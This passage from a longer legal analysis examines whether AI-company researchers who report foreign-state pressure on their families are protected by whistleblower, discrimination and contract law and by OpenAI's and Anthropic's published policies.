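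California has had a whistleblower law aimed at AI developers since January 2026, as part of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) described the bill in July 2025 as protecting employees who spoke up about "critical risks", meaning events that could cause more than 100 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage. In the final Act, the legislature lowered the threshold for deaths or injuries to 50 but narrowed the protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

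Dana trains models, so she is probably not a covered employee. A member of the security team might be, so the person who receives her report could have a protection that she lacks.

The range of protected subjects is narrow too. A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. Even the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The Act covers foreign pressure mostly indirectly. Large developers must publish and follow the security practices they use to protect unreleased weights, so a covered employee could claim protection for reporting that her employer was ignoring those practices after a foreign approach.

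A federal bill would protect Dana better. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S.1792, in May 2025 with bipartisan support. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the bill would protect disclosures about security vulnerabilities that could allow foreign countries to steal model weights or algorithmic secrets, even if the employee can't point to a breach of the law. It would also cover disclosures about a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Dana could report to the government or inside the company, and no contract could waive her rights.

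It is still doubtful that a visit to Dana's father counts as a security vulnerability. The bill defines one as a failure or lapse in security that could let somebody acquire AI technology, and Dana's security has not failed. If the visitors had already known her manager's name, she could say that somebody had leaked the staff directory, which sounds more like a lapse. The drafters were presumably thinking of problems like unsecured servers. They could remove the doubt by listing a foreign state's attempts to recruit or coerce staff as a protected subject.

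According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the bill would allow an employee who suffered retaliation to get her job back, along with double back pay, compensation for other losses and her legal fees, but not punitive damages. Bullock and Arnold thought in June 2025 that it was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, though they warned that federal legislation is difficult in general. Congress had not passed it then, and it protects no one unless it becomes law, so an employee would need to check its status before relying on it.

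### What a stock-market listing adds

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report certain kinds of suspected wrongdoing to a federal agency or a supervisor. It covers mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, and other fraud on shareholders. Staff at Google and Meta already have this protection, and staff at a private AI company gain it when the company lists its shares.

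This gives Dana little protection, because visiting a man and asking about his daughter does not defraud shareholders. She might have a stronger claim if the officials had posed as recruiters online, since the statute lists wire fraud and refers to "any conduct" that the employee reasonably believes to be a violation. That argument resembles the one that succeeded in *McVeigh*, but an employer would reply that Congress was concerned with corporate fraud.

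Whether a company is publicly listed matters more to an employee who knows what it has told investors. Anthropic's filing, as paraphrased in news reports, describes foreign pressure on staff as something that could happen. Suppose a listed company used similar words after its security team had received a dozen reports of such pressure. An employee who told a supervisor that investors were being misled would also be reporting her employer rather than the foreign state, and she would have a plausible claim under section 806 if she were punished for it.

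Claims under section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley start with OSHA, the Department of Labor's workplace safety agency. Wilson and colleagues harshly criticize how slowly OSHA handles aviation complaints, which fall under a similar law. Its investigation of a complaint by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett took nearly four years. An employee with a Sarbanes-Oxley claim can at least move it to federal court if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days.

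Section 1513(e) of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to retaliate against someone, including by interfering with their job, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. Wilson and colleagues report that OpenAI employees invoked it in a July 2024 complaint about the company's confidentiality agreements. The information need not concern wrongdoing by the employer, so the provision is a very good fit for a researcher who tells the FBI about a threat. But only a prosecutor can bring the charge, intent to retaliate is hard to prove, and a conviction would not in itself give Dana her job back.

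No court has ruled on a case quite like hers, so the table below is an estimate of how each law would treat three reports.

| Law | "Officials asked my father about me" | "They threatened him to get company secrets" | "Our company is ignoring a hole in its security" |
|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Doubtful | Probably protected | Protected if the hole breaks a law or rule |
| California public-policy tort (mainly dismissal) | Unlikely | Arguable, and stronger if she told the FBI | Protected if it breaks a law that serves the public |
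| SB 53 | No | No | Protected for covered employees, if it breaks the Act or creates a catastrophic risk |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (if enacted) | Doubtful | Arguable | Protected |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 (listed companies) | No | Arguable if it involves wire fraud | Protected if the company misled investors |
| Federal criminal code, section 1513(e) | Doubtful | Protected if she told law enforcement | Protected if she told law enforcement of a federal offence |

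Whistleblower laws leave a gap, but in California it is narrower than their purpose would suggest, because the text of section 1102.5 does not limit it to the employer's misconduct. Protection is weakest in the first column, which describes the report that a no-fault promise is most meant to encourage.

### Discrimination law

Dana may have a claim that does not depend on her report. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees from treating people worse because of their national origin, meaning the country where they or their ancestors were born. If the company restricts Dana but not a colleague from Ohio whose in-laws live in the same foreign city, having a father there probably does not explain the difference.

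A careful company would apply the same rule to both of them. Its lawyers would say that the rule concerns relatives within a foreign state's reach, wherever the employee was born. The rule would still fall far more heavily on immigrants. Under Title VII, employees can challenge a neutral rule with that effect, and the employer must then show that the rule is job-related and a business necessity. Protecting model weights sounds like a strong justification, but the company would have to explain why it needed to dismiss the employee instead of limiting their access. Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing such cases since an April 2025 executive order, but employees can still sue.

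Title VII's national-security exception lets an employer reject or remove someone only if that person has not met, or no longer meets, a security requirement that the government imposes on the job under a statute or executive order. A company whose contract requires a security clearance could use the exception to remove an employee who lost hers. A private company's own belief that employees with fathers abroad are security risks does not qualify. Export controls, which can restrict what a foreign national may see, raise separate questions.

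For an employer with more than 500 staff, Title VII caps compensation for distress and punitive damages at a combined $300,000, not counting back pay. California's discrimination law has no such cap, so a claim under it would usually be better for an employee in San Francisco.

Visa status gets less protection than national origin. Another federal law, section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code, forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire and fire. But it protects only US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum, and permanent residents who apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. It doesn't protect Dana, who is on an H-1B, or a colleague who has held a green card for ten years and never applied for citizenship. The law also doesn't cover promotions or access, so even a protected employee could not use it to get back to working on the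 next model.

Dana may have some recourse. Federal courts in California have read section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866, as forbidding discrimination against non-citizens in contracts, including employment contracts. A company would risk violating that law if it barred all visa holders from its weights, but probably not if it restricted only Dana because of what she reported about her father.

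### Places where dismissal needs a reason

Some of the same companies have staff in countries where the employer has to justify a dismissal. In the United Kingdom, employees can claim unfair dismissal after two years of service. On 1 January 2027, that period falls to six months and the cap on compensation ends. The employer must show a fair reason, such as misconduct, incapability or redundancy, and must have acted reasonably in treating it as enough to dismiss.

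British whistleblowing law has no qualifying period, so it would cover a reporter in London from her first day at work. It applies to information that tends to show that somebody has committed a crime or is likely to, provided the worker reasonably believes that disclosing it is in the public interest. The crime can take place abroad and can be a crime under foreign law. In *Hibbins v Hesters Way Neighbourhood Project* (2008), a charity worker had told the police about a man wanted for rape, and an appeal tribunal held that the wrongdoer could be anybody. The California Supreme Court never answered that question. British law also covers treatment short of dismissal, so the reporter could complain about a lost promotion without first losing her job.

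Unlike Dana's employer, a British employer can defeat an unfair dismissal claim by showing that it acted to safeguard national security. It is unclear how far a private company could rely on this defence if no ministry had asked it to act, but an AI company would have a better chance than most. Pressure from a customer can also justify a dismissal, though a tribunal will ask what the employer did to avoid an injustice.

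Germany is stricter on that last point. By statute, once someone has worked for six months in a workplace with more than ten employees, the employer can dismiss her only for a reason connected with her person, her conduct or the needs of the business. A small new office in Munich might have too few staff for the statute to apply. If there is an elected works council, the employer must hear its views first, or the dismissal is void. When a third party demands a dismissal, German courts require the employer to stand up for the employee and try to change the third party's mind. It may dismiss her only if it would otherwise suffer serious harm. This doctrine addresses the worst case in the earlier table, where an important customer wants Dana gone, more directly than anything in American law. It would not always save her, because a customer worth $50 million can do serious harm, but the company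 would have to argue with the customer before giving in.

Montana is the only American state that generally requires employers to have good cause for dismissal. Its 1987 law protects employees who have finished a probationary period, normally 12 months. Good cause includes any legitimate business reason, so an employer might well persuade a court that a credible foreign threat was enough. An employee who wins can recover up to four years' pay and benefits, less what she earned or could have earned elsewhere, and punitive damages only for actual fraud or malice. That is a known and possibly large sum, more than Dana can count on in San Francisco. But the law covers only people who have lost their jobs, so a company could still keep a researcher in Montana employed and remove her access to everything.

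## Does a published no-retaliation policy bind the company?

Dana's company can promise her more than the law requires, and the easiest way is to publish a policy. Suppose it has posted a policy on its intranet that nobody will suffer for raising a concern. Dana reads it, reports the officials' visit, and loses her job in the spring. She can sue for breach of that promise only if the policy was part of her employment contract. She never negotiated the policy and may not have signed anything that mentions it.

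### When a handbook becomes a contract

American courts used to treat a handbook as a statement of the employer's intentions, which the employer could change at any time. *Employee Handbooks and Policy Statements* (Befort, 2017) describes how courts began to enforce some handbooks in the 1980s. A leading case is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc.* (1985). Richard Woolley joined the drug company in 1969 as an engineering section head, without a written contract, and read its personnel manual a few weeks later. In 1978, about a month after he submitted a report on piping problems in one of the company's buildings, his supervisors told him that a general manager had lost confidence in him and asked him to resign. He refused, and they fired him.

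Woolley argued that the manual allowed the company to fire him only for cause and only after certain steps. Hoffmann-La Roche replied that the manual merely expressed its "philosophy". The court held that a promise like this can bind an employer unless the manual carries a clear and prominent disclaimer, and that judges should read a manual as employees would reasonably understand it. The court observed that the company had almost always followed the manual, even though it thought it had no duty to. Many employers probably also intend to keep their policies but would rather not give anyone the right to enforce them.

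Courts in most states now take a similar approach, treating a handbook as the offer of a unilateral contract, in which one side makes a promise and the other accepts by doing something. Someone who offers a reward for a lost dog, for example, owes the money to whoever brings it back, even though the finder never promised to look. Employees accept the handbook's offer by continuing to work.

A few states rely on promissory estoppel, under which a court enforces a promise because someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. This can be worth less to the employee. Befort notes that some courts ask her to prove she personally relied on the promise, and that she may recover only what she lost by relying on it.

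The American Law Institute's *Employment Law*, usually called the Restatement of Employment Law, summarizes state law, and judges often consult it but need not follow it. Under its section 2.05, a policy statement binds an employer if employees had access to it and if, "reasonably read in context", it limits the employer's power to dismiss them. The statement stays binding until the employer modifies or revokes it. Whether a particular employer agreed to such limits is normally a question of fact, as Garrison's (2016) article on the Restatement explains, so a case like Dana's could well go to a jury.

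Section 2.05 concerns only dismissal, so it gives little protection to an employee who keeps her job but loses her projects. Georgia, Florida and Missouri also don't follow the section and still treat handbooks as unenforceable, so the same policy could bind a company in its San Francisco office but not in its Atlanta one.

Employers responded to these decisions by adding disclaimers, which typically state that nothing in the handbook is a contract and that employment remains at will. New Jersey courts require a disclaimer to be clear and very prominent. Under the state's model jury instructions, it must state plainly that the employer can fire anyone at any time, with or without cause. Most courts refuse to enforce a handbook whose disclaimer meets a standard like this, and Befort thinks disclaimers are now so common that most handbooks are unenforceable again.

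### Disclaimers and signed contracts in California

California judges give disclaimers less weight. John Guz lost his job at Bechtel, an engineering company, when it closed his unit and moved the work to another office. Bechtel had a disclaimer saying that employees had no agreements guaranteeing continuous service, but other policies set out how it would choose people for layoff and help them find another job there. In *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc* (2000), the California Supreme Court decided that the disclaimer was evidence of what the parties had agreed but did not settle the matter. A jury could find that Bechtel had bound itself to the specific procedures it had written down.

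Guz still lost his main argument, because nothing in those procedures limited Bechtel's freedom to close a whole unit, even if its managers did so partly because they were dissatisfied with the unit's work. This matters to Dana, who has always feared a reorganisation. A no-retaliation policy would help her more than Bechtel's rules helped Guz, since it forbids dismissing her for reporting, whatever procedure the company uses. But she would have to show that the company closed her team because of her report.

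Guz also argued that the duty of good faith, which the law reads into every contract, should stop an employer from treating people unfairly. The court answered that this duty protects only what the parties agreed to. So to win, Dana has to show that the company broke a promise, not just that it was unfair to fire someone who trusted it.

An at-will clause in a signed contract is a bigger obstacle to an employee's claim than a handbook disclaimer. In the California Supreme Court's *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide*, the employee conceded that a clear at-will clause in a signed contract would defeat any earlier or simultaneous implied agreement to dismiss only for good cause. When the at-will language appears only in a handbook, an employee can still win, as one did against the Salvation Army in a 2008 appeal cited in Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024). Dana's contract has the standard terms, so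 she probably signed an at-will clause with her offer letter.

Her lawyer would have two replies. The first is that the company published its policy after she signed, so the policy is a later promise that changed the earlier terms. Many offer letters rule out this argument by requiring a signed document to change at-will status. The second is that the clause and the policy don't conflict. As the judges in *Guz* noted, an employer can limit its right to dismiss in some situations and keep it in others. The company would remain free to fire her for any reason except her report. This seems the more natural reading, since a no-retaliation policy that let the company fire people for reporting would be pointless. But the company could still argue that she signed the at-will clause.

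If the company only cuts her duties, the at-will clause she signed may matter less, because such clauses usually deal with ending the job. In 1995 the same court held that a written policy against demotion without good cause can become part of an employment contract.

If she won, she could recover only contract damages, because *Guz* rules out tort damages for an employer's breach of contract, even one committed in bad faith. Since the company could otherwise dismiss her at any time, a court would also have to guess how long she would have kept her job. A binding policy therefore adds something to D, the cost of breaking the promise in the earlier model, but perhaps not very much.

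### How Pacific Bell withdrew its promise

Even a binding policy may not last. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell adopted a Management Employment Security Policy. It offered reassignment and retraining to all managers who continued to meet the company's changing expectations, even if their jobs disappeared. Pacific Bell said it would maintain the policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In written questions and answers, it explained that this condition referred to a serious financial situation and was not meant as an "easy out".

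In January 1990 the chief executive wrote to managers that the company might not be able to keep the policy. In October 1991 the company announced that it would end the policy on 1 April 1992 to gain more flexibility to compete. The replacement was fairly generous, with better pensions for managers who stayed and the option of severance pay for those who left.

Sixty former managers sued. Fifty-two lost because they had signed away their claims when they left, but the other eight had not. Pacific Bell told the federal trial court it would not try to prove that its business plan had suffered, and the court ruled for the eight. Pacific Bell appealed, and the federal appeals court asked the California Supreme Court whether an employer may withdraw such a policy even if the policy's stated condition has not occurred.

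In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that an employer can end a job-security policy of indefinite duration if it does so after a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice, and does not interfere with vested benefits. Vested benefits are those the employee has already earned, such as the pension built up so far.

The majority reasoned that Pacific Bell had made the promise on its own and could end it on its own, and that job security does not vest as a pension does. The company did not have to offer anything new in return, because managers who kept working accepted the new terms, just as they had accepted the old ones. The majority also rejected the argument that a promise the company could withdraw was worthless, since Pacific Bell had to follow the policy while it was in force and the managers had enjoyed about six years of protection.

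A contract that lasts until a definite event normally binds both sides until then. The majority thought the policy's remaining condition, a material change to the business plan, was too vague to count as a definite event, so they treated the policy as having no fixed end.

Chief Justice Ronald George, writing for the three dissenters, found this baffling. Pacific Bell had never claimed that the condition couldn't be measured, and had declined to argue that the condition had been met. He objected that employers make these promises to keep staff in good times and could now drop them in bad times, when staff need them. On the majority's view, he wrote, the promise was "only as good as the employer's desire to keep the promise". A no-fault promise has the same weakness. The eight managers then lost in the federal courts because the answer settled that Pacific Bell had been entitled to end the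 policy (*Asmus v. Pacific Bell*, Ninth Circuit).

Most states that have considered the question agree with California. Arizona was the main exception the judges discussed. ITT had promised to lay off its newest employees first. It rewrote the rule and, ten days after the new one took effect, laid off people the old one would have protected. In 1999, Arizona's Supreme Court held that an employer needs its employees' agreement to change a binding policy, and that merely staying at work does not count as agreement.

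Section 2.06 of the Restatement follows the majority. An employer may change or revoke a policy for the future if it gives reasonable advance notice, but it may not take away rights that employees have already acquired, including through reasonable reliance on a promise.

### If Dana reported before the withdrawal

Suppose Dana reports in March, while the policy is in force. In September a new chief executive announces that the policy will end the following April. In May, after it has ended, the company dismisses her and says openly that her father's visitors are the reason. The judges in *Asmus* did not have to consider a case like hers.

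The company would argue that its promise bound it only while the policy lasted. The company gave seven months' notice, slightly more than Pacific Bell gave its managers before ending its policy. Job security doesn't vest, so after April she had no more protection than a colleague who had never reported anything.

Dana's lawyer would return to the lost dog example. The owner can withdraw the reward while people are still looking, but not after somebody has brought the dog home. Pacific Bell's managers did nothing in return for their policy except go on working, but Dana did what the company had invited her to do, and she can't take the information back. Her claim looks more like a claim to a bonus she has earned than a general hope of keeping her job, and section 2.06 would help her because she relied on the promise.

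Neither argument is settled law, but Dana's seems better, especially if the company withdrew the policy with her in mind. The majority in *Asmus* noted that nobody had accused Pacific Bell of bad faith. Still, the question is open, and an employee deciding whether to report needs more assurance than that.

A company could remove most of the doubt by adding one sentence, saying that the promise covers every report made while the policy is in force and lasts five years from the date of the report. Because the period is fixed, a court should not need to decide what counts as reasonable notice. The sentence would constrain the company only if it later wanted to break the promise.

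### What OpenAI's policy covers

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is dated 12 January, and a copy saved in July had the same date. It covers "OpenAI Personnel", which includes employees, interns, agents, contract workers and anyone else who provides services to the company. Former employees and job applicants are protected only under an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires it.

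The main text of OpenAI's policy has no disclaimer, and a court could easily read one sentence as a promise: "OpenAI will protect you from Retaliation for raising concerns in good faith". The document is also formal and detailed, and the judges in *Guz* thought employees were more likely to rely on such policies as terms of their job. OpenAI could still point to employees' signed contracts.

Staff may report AI safety concerns, meaning concerns that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. They may also report misconduct, which OpenAI defines as conduct that breaks a law, a regulation or company policy, or creates a health and safety risk at work. The misconduct can be by OpenAI's own people or by "third parties we work with", such as suppliers or partners.

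A foreign official who visits Dana's father doesn't work for OpenAI or with it, and he may have broken no law. The result might differ if his ministry were one of OpenAI's business partners. That could happen, since prosecutors allege that Alfozan searched for details of OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry.

An employee who reports a polite visit because she is unsure what to make of it may fall outside the policy's protection, even though OpenAI invites such reports. It welcomes reports of misconduct that isn't on its list, and it tells employees who are unsure whether something qualifies to "tell us anyway". An ordinary reader would probably conclude that the company wanted to hear about a worrying call from home. But OpenAI defines a report in good faith as one based on a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs attention.

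Some of OpenAI's examples of misconduct, including undisclosed relationships and unauthorised disclosure to third parties, could describe Dana's own situation. Her father told the visitors roughly what she does, so she might wonder whether making a report would mean reporting herself.

The definition of retaliation is broad. It covers dismissal, demotion, harassment, reduced responsibilities and a pattern of deliberately isolating someone because she raised a concern. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is reasonable, because otherwise a poor performer could make herself hard to dismiss by filing a report. But the exclusion could hurt Dana badly, because an honest bad review after her access was suspended would not count as retaliation.

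When people report certain kinds of concern, such as harassment or discrimination, OpenAI may ask them 30 to 45 days after it closes the investigation whether anyone has retaliated. Even if OpenAI checked with Dana, it could easily do so before the reorganisation she is worried about.

Her position is stronger if she goes to the FBI. Under the policy, staff may always report concerns to law enforcement without telling OpenAI first, and they are protected from retaliation when they do so in good faith.

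### What Anthropic has published

In November 2025 Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, that it had a non-public whistleblowing policy and expected to share more soon. It then published its RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy, which has a February 2026 version. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out how Anthropic will manage the risks of more capable models.

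The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) stresses that it is not a complete whistleblowing policy, since it does not cover every violation of the law or misconduct unrelated to the RSP. Anthropic handles those under other policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote. It summarises them on the *Voluntary Commitments* page of its transparency hub. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the hub described three main channels for safety concerns, with confidentiality protections so that staff need not fear retaliation.

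So if Dana worked at Anthropic, the published policy would not protect her for reporting that a foreign official had visited her family, because the visit is not a breach of the RSP by Anthropic. It might protect her if she reported that the company was neglecting security measures the RSP required, and mentioned the visit as her reason for worrying. An unpublished policy may cover a report of the visit itself. Dana could read that policy as an employee, but a journalist or a researcher considering a job at Anthropic could not.

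Anthropic and OpenAI both count reduced duties or reassignment as retaliation. This is a problem when an employee reports foreign pressure, because even a sensible protective measure, such as suspending Dana's access for a few weeks, reduces her duties. The company could leave her access in place because suspending it would breach the policy, but that would be reckless. More likely, it would argue, as it might in a whistleblower case, that it was responding to the officials and not to her report. On that reading, the policy would also allow it to move her permanently. Neither company's general list of retaliatory acts solves this, and a contract would be a better place to define when a restriction becomes a punishment.

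Either company could at least cover Dana by adding a short statement that its policy protects anyone who reports contact from a foreign official, whether or not anybody has broken a rule.

Other developers are harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) covers eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies, but it dates from November 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic published the policies described here. Its questions are still useful. The Institute asked which concerns each company's policy covers, starting with violations of the law, violations of the company's public safety framework, and credible safety concerns that may break no specific policy. A foreign official's visit doesn't fit neatly into any of these, which suggests that the people who assess whistleblowing policies have also been thinking mostly about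 misconduct by the company.

The survey also covered whether the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Dana might want to know this too, since a senior manager could be the one who dismisses her.

### The pause pledge

Anthropic has already withdrawn a published commitment that became burdensome. Earlier versions of its RSP included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version keeps some narrower commitments for when Anthropic is ahead.

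Anthropic had reasons to revise its policy. If it stopped development while its rivals carried on, it would fall behind, and the models it was worried about might get built anyway. It also said that two years under the old policy had shown how hard it is to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*. A pledge to stop at a threshold is difficult to apply if nobody can agree where it is.

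Defenders of the rewrite point out that changing a policy is different from violating it. That is a fair distinction, and the majority in *Asmus* drew much the same one. The pause pledge is also an imperfect comparison, because it was addressed to the world at large and few people had given anything up in exchange for it, whereas someone who has reported foreign pressure has. But a company could change its no-retaliation policy just as openly, with an equally sensible explanation, and still leave her exposed. It might say, for example, that it had underestimated how hard it is to judge which employees are at risk.

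Anthropic has continued to revise the RSP. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Frequent revision is sensible for a document about fast-moving technology, but a promise to staff should probably be in one that the company has less reason to revise.

### What publishing still achieves

Each version of the RSP includes a changelog with the dates of earlier versions, so anyone can compare the texts and see what the company removed. Staff cannot do this with an unpublished policy unless somebody has kept a copy. Publication also lets Dana read the terms at home or show them to a lawyer before anyone at work knows she has something to report.

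A published policy also exposes the company to criticism. Before Anthropic's policy came out, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argued that OpenAI's was too general to reassure at-will employees who could lose lucrative payouts if the company fired them. OpenAI has since revised its policy, and Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* suggested that the two companies' policies could push others to follow. Such pressure can improve a policy's wording, but it does much less to make a company honour the policy, because critics can't see how the company treated someone whose report was confidential.

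A published policy is also useful evidence, even where it isn't a contract. If Dana sues under section 1102.5 and the company ignored its own written procedure, it will find it harder to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. OpenAI, for instance, aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, in ordinary circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. If a company did neither but reorganised her team, a jury might question its motives.

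A large California developer could also put its no-fault promise among the security practices that SB 53 already requires it to publish and follow. It could reasonably argue that early reports of foreign pressure help protect the weights. If it later made a material change, it would have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Breaking the promise would arguably violate the Act, which carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But only the state's Attorney General can seek that penalty, and none of the money would go to Dana.

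## What could an individual contract add?

A contract that Dana and her company both signed would settle some of the doubts about a published policy. It would clearly bind the company, which could not end it just by giving notice, and it could define in advance when a precaution becomes a punishment. No AI company is publicly known to offer its researchers a contract term about foreign pressure, but companies seldom publish ordinary employment contracts, so one may do so privately.

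Some AI executives already have the kind of terms Dana would need. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) describes the contract of Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer. If the company dismisses him without cause, or he leaves for good reason, he gets 12 months' salary, health coverage payments and extra vesting, which lets him keep more of his stock. A separate term can make his unvested options vest early if control of the company changes. According to the prospectus, that early vesting would have been worth about $134 million at the end of 2025.

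Companies offer change-of-control payments partly because an executive who expects a buyer to replace him may resist a sale that would be good for shareholders. The payment makes it safe for him to act in the company's interest. Dana's company wants her to report foreign pressure, which also puts her job at risk.

Union contracts are the other precedent. Most of them allow discipline only for just cause, and a neutral arbitrator settles disputes. Researchers at the leading US developers generally have no union contract, so Dana would have to negotiate these terms alone unless her company offered them to everyone.

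### Dismissal only for stated reasons

The most obvious term is a just-cause clause, which allows dismissal only for stated reasons that the employer must be able to show. Dana's clause might last two years from the day she reports. During that time, the company could still dismiss her for reasons such as theft or poor work that continued after a warning. If it dismissed her for any other reason, a court could award her the pay she lost.

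The definition of cause matters more than the length of the period. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), an employer had fired an insurance executive after two colleagues accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied. The California Supreme Court held that a jury should ask whether the employer had reached its conclusion honestly, after an appropriate investigation, and for reasons that were not trivial or pretextual. The jury should not decide whether the harassment had happened. That case concerned an implied promise to dismiss only for good cause, and the court left room for a different test where a contract spells the promise out.

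A head of security who honestly believes that Dana's father makes her a risk could probably pass the *Cotran* test. So Dana's contract should say that the pressure she reported, and the family ties that made it possible, are not cause for dismissal. It should also let whoever hears a dispute decide the facts afresh.

The company's simplest way around the clause would be to lay Dana off. Executives' contracts usually deal with this by counting a layoff as dismissal without cause, so the executive gets severance whatever the reason for the layoff. If Dana's contract did the same, she wouldn't need to prove why the company closed her team.

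The company could also wait until the two years are up, though by then it may have calmed down or the officials may have lost interest. A longer period would protect Dana better but worry the company more, because an employee who hears that layoffs are coming could report an odd message from a recruiter to become expensive to dismiss. A reasonable compromise might be two years, restarting only if a foreign state makes a new approach.

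### Who has to prove the reason

Under an ordinary just-cause clause, the two sides might still argue whether the company's stated reason was the real one. The contract could therefore treat any adverse action during the two years as punishment unless the company proves otherwise.

California's 90-day presumption is already a weaker version of this. Crowell & Moring's *Amendments to California’s Retaliation Law Lighten the Burden for Employees*, a law firm's summary, explains that the presumption makes it easier for an employee to establish an initial case. But once the company gave a legitimate reason, Dana would have to show that it was false. The stricter *Lawson* test would make the company prove its case, but only if section 1102.5 covers her report, and it may not cover a report of a polite visit.

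A contract could apply the stricter test to every report of foreign pressure. The company would have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action against an employee who had reported nothing and had no relatives abroad. Without the condition about relatives, the company could say it was reacting to where the employee's family lives rather than to the report.

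This would raise the chance of proving a breach, but the company would still write most of the evidence. A manager who wanted Dana gone could start recording small faults, or include her in a layoff of 30 people. The contract could entitle her to see how the company chose the other 29.

### What a court would award

If Dana won, a judge would almost certainly not give her the job back. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3390* lists obligations that California courts cannot specifically enforce (order a party to carry out), including an obligation "to employ another in personal service". The federal court in *DK Holdings v. Miva, Inc* (2016) gave the traditional reasons for this rule. Judges would find it hard to supervise the work, and forcing an employer and employee back together often causes friction.

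She could not get round this by asking a court to forbid the company to dismiss her. *Civil Code section 3423* (Public.Law) generally bars courts from granting an injunction to prevent the breach of a contract that they would not specifically enforce. It makes an exception for written contracts for services of a "special, unique, unusual, extraordinary, or intellectual character". A leading AI researcher's work might well fit that description, but the exception mainly helps employers, such as a film studio that wants to stop its star from working for a rival.

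That leaves money, and Dana would recover less of it if she found another job. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year and another $400,000 of her stock vests each year (both figures are invented). If the company dismisses her right after she reports, she loses up to $1.4 million over the two protected years. If after six months she finds a job that pays $500,000 a year in total, her loss falls to $650,000. If a rival hires her within a month on the same terms, she loses at most about $58,000. The company would therefore pay least to dismiss the researchers other companies most want.

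The law also deducts what she could have earned with reasonable effort, but she doesn't have to accept just any job. In the leading California case, Twentieth Century-Fox cancelled a musical in 1966 for which it had guaranteed the actress Shirley MacLaine $750,000, and offered her a western at the same pay. She refused and sued. In 1970 the California Supreme Court upheld her right to the full sum, because an employee need not take work that is "different or inferior". Dana could likewise refuse a job testing payroll software.

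### Fixing the sum in advance

The contract could avoid much of this arithmetic with liquidated damages, a sum the parties fix in advance and the company owes if it breaks the promise. California treated such terms in most contracts with suspicion until it changed its rule in 1977. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1671*, a clause like Dana's is now valid unless the party attacking it, here the company, shows that it was unreasonable "under the circumstances existing at the time the contract was made".

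It would succeed if the sum were too large. ELFA's *Liquidated Damage Clauses*, a legal summary from an equipment-finance trade body, gives the California Supreme Court's test from 1998. A sum is an unenforceable penalty if it is out of proportion to the losses that the two sides could have expected a breach to cause. For Dana, those losses range from about $58,000 to $1.4 million. A year's pay and vesting, $700,000, is well within that range. A sum of $10 million would be enough to deter a company that gains $5 million by removing her, but it probably would not be enforceable, because the test depends on her expected losses and not on the company's gain.

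The company can't make a penalty clause enforceable by promising not to contest it. Akin Gump's *Parties Cannot Waive California's Prohibition on Unenforceable Penalties* (2014) describes a borrower who had settled a debt and agreed not to contest the damages clause. He then missed a payment deadline, and the lender obtained a judgment for $58,829.35, of which $58,101.85 was "punitive damages". The court set the penalty aside despite his waiver. This rule protects borrowers, but it also prevents a company from reassuring its employees by binding itself to pay a large penalty.

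A single sum for every breach is risky too, because $700,000 would look like a penalty for a letter sent a week late. The contract could instead set a daily amount for smaller breaches, such as $2,000 for each day that a restriction runs past its limit. That is roughly what Dana earns in a day, including stock. She could also claim it when the company keeps paying her but gives her nothing useful to do, a harm that is otherwise very hard to value in money.

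### Severance and stock

Rao's contract instead leaves Anthropic free to dismiss him without cause but requires the company to pay him if it does. Because the payment is the agreed price of something the company is allowed to do, a court is less likely to see it as a penalty for breach. The contract can also let him keep the money even if he finds another job the next day.

A "good reason" term would be especially useful to Dana. In executives' contracts it usually covers a serious cut in duties or pay, or a forced move to another city. An executive can then resign and collect severance as if dismissed. With the same term, Dana would not have to stay in a job with no work until the company formally ended it.

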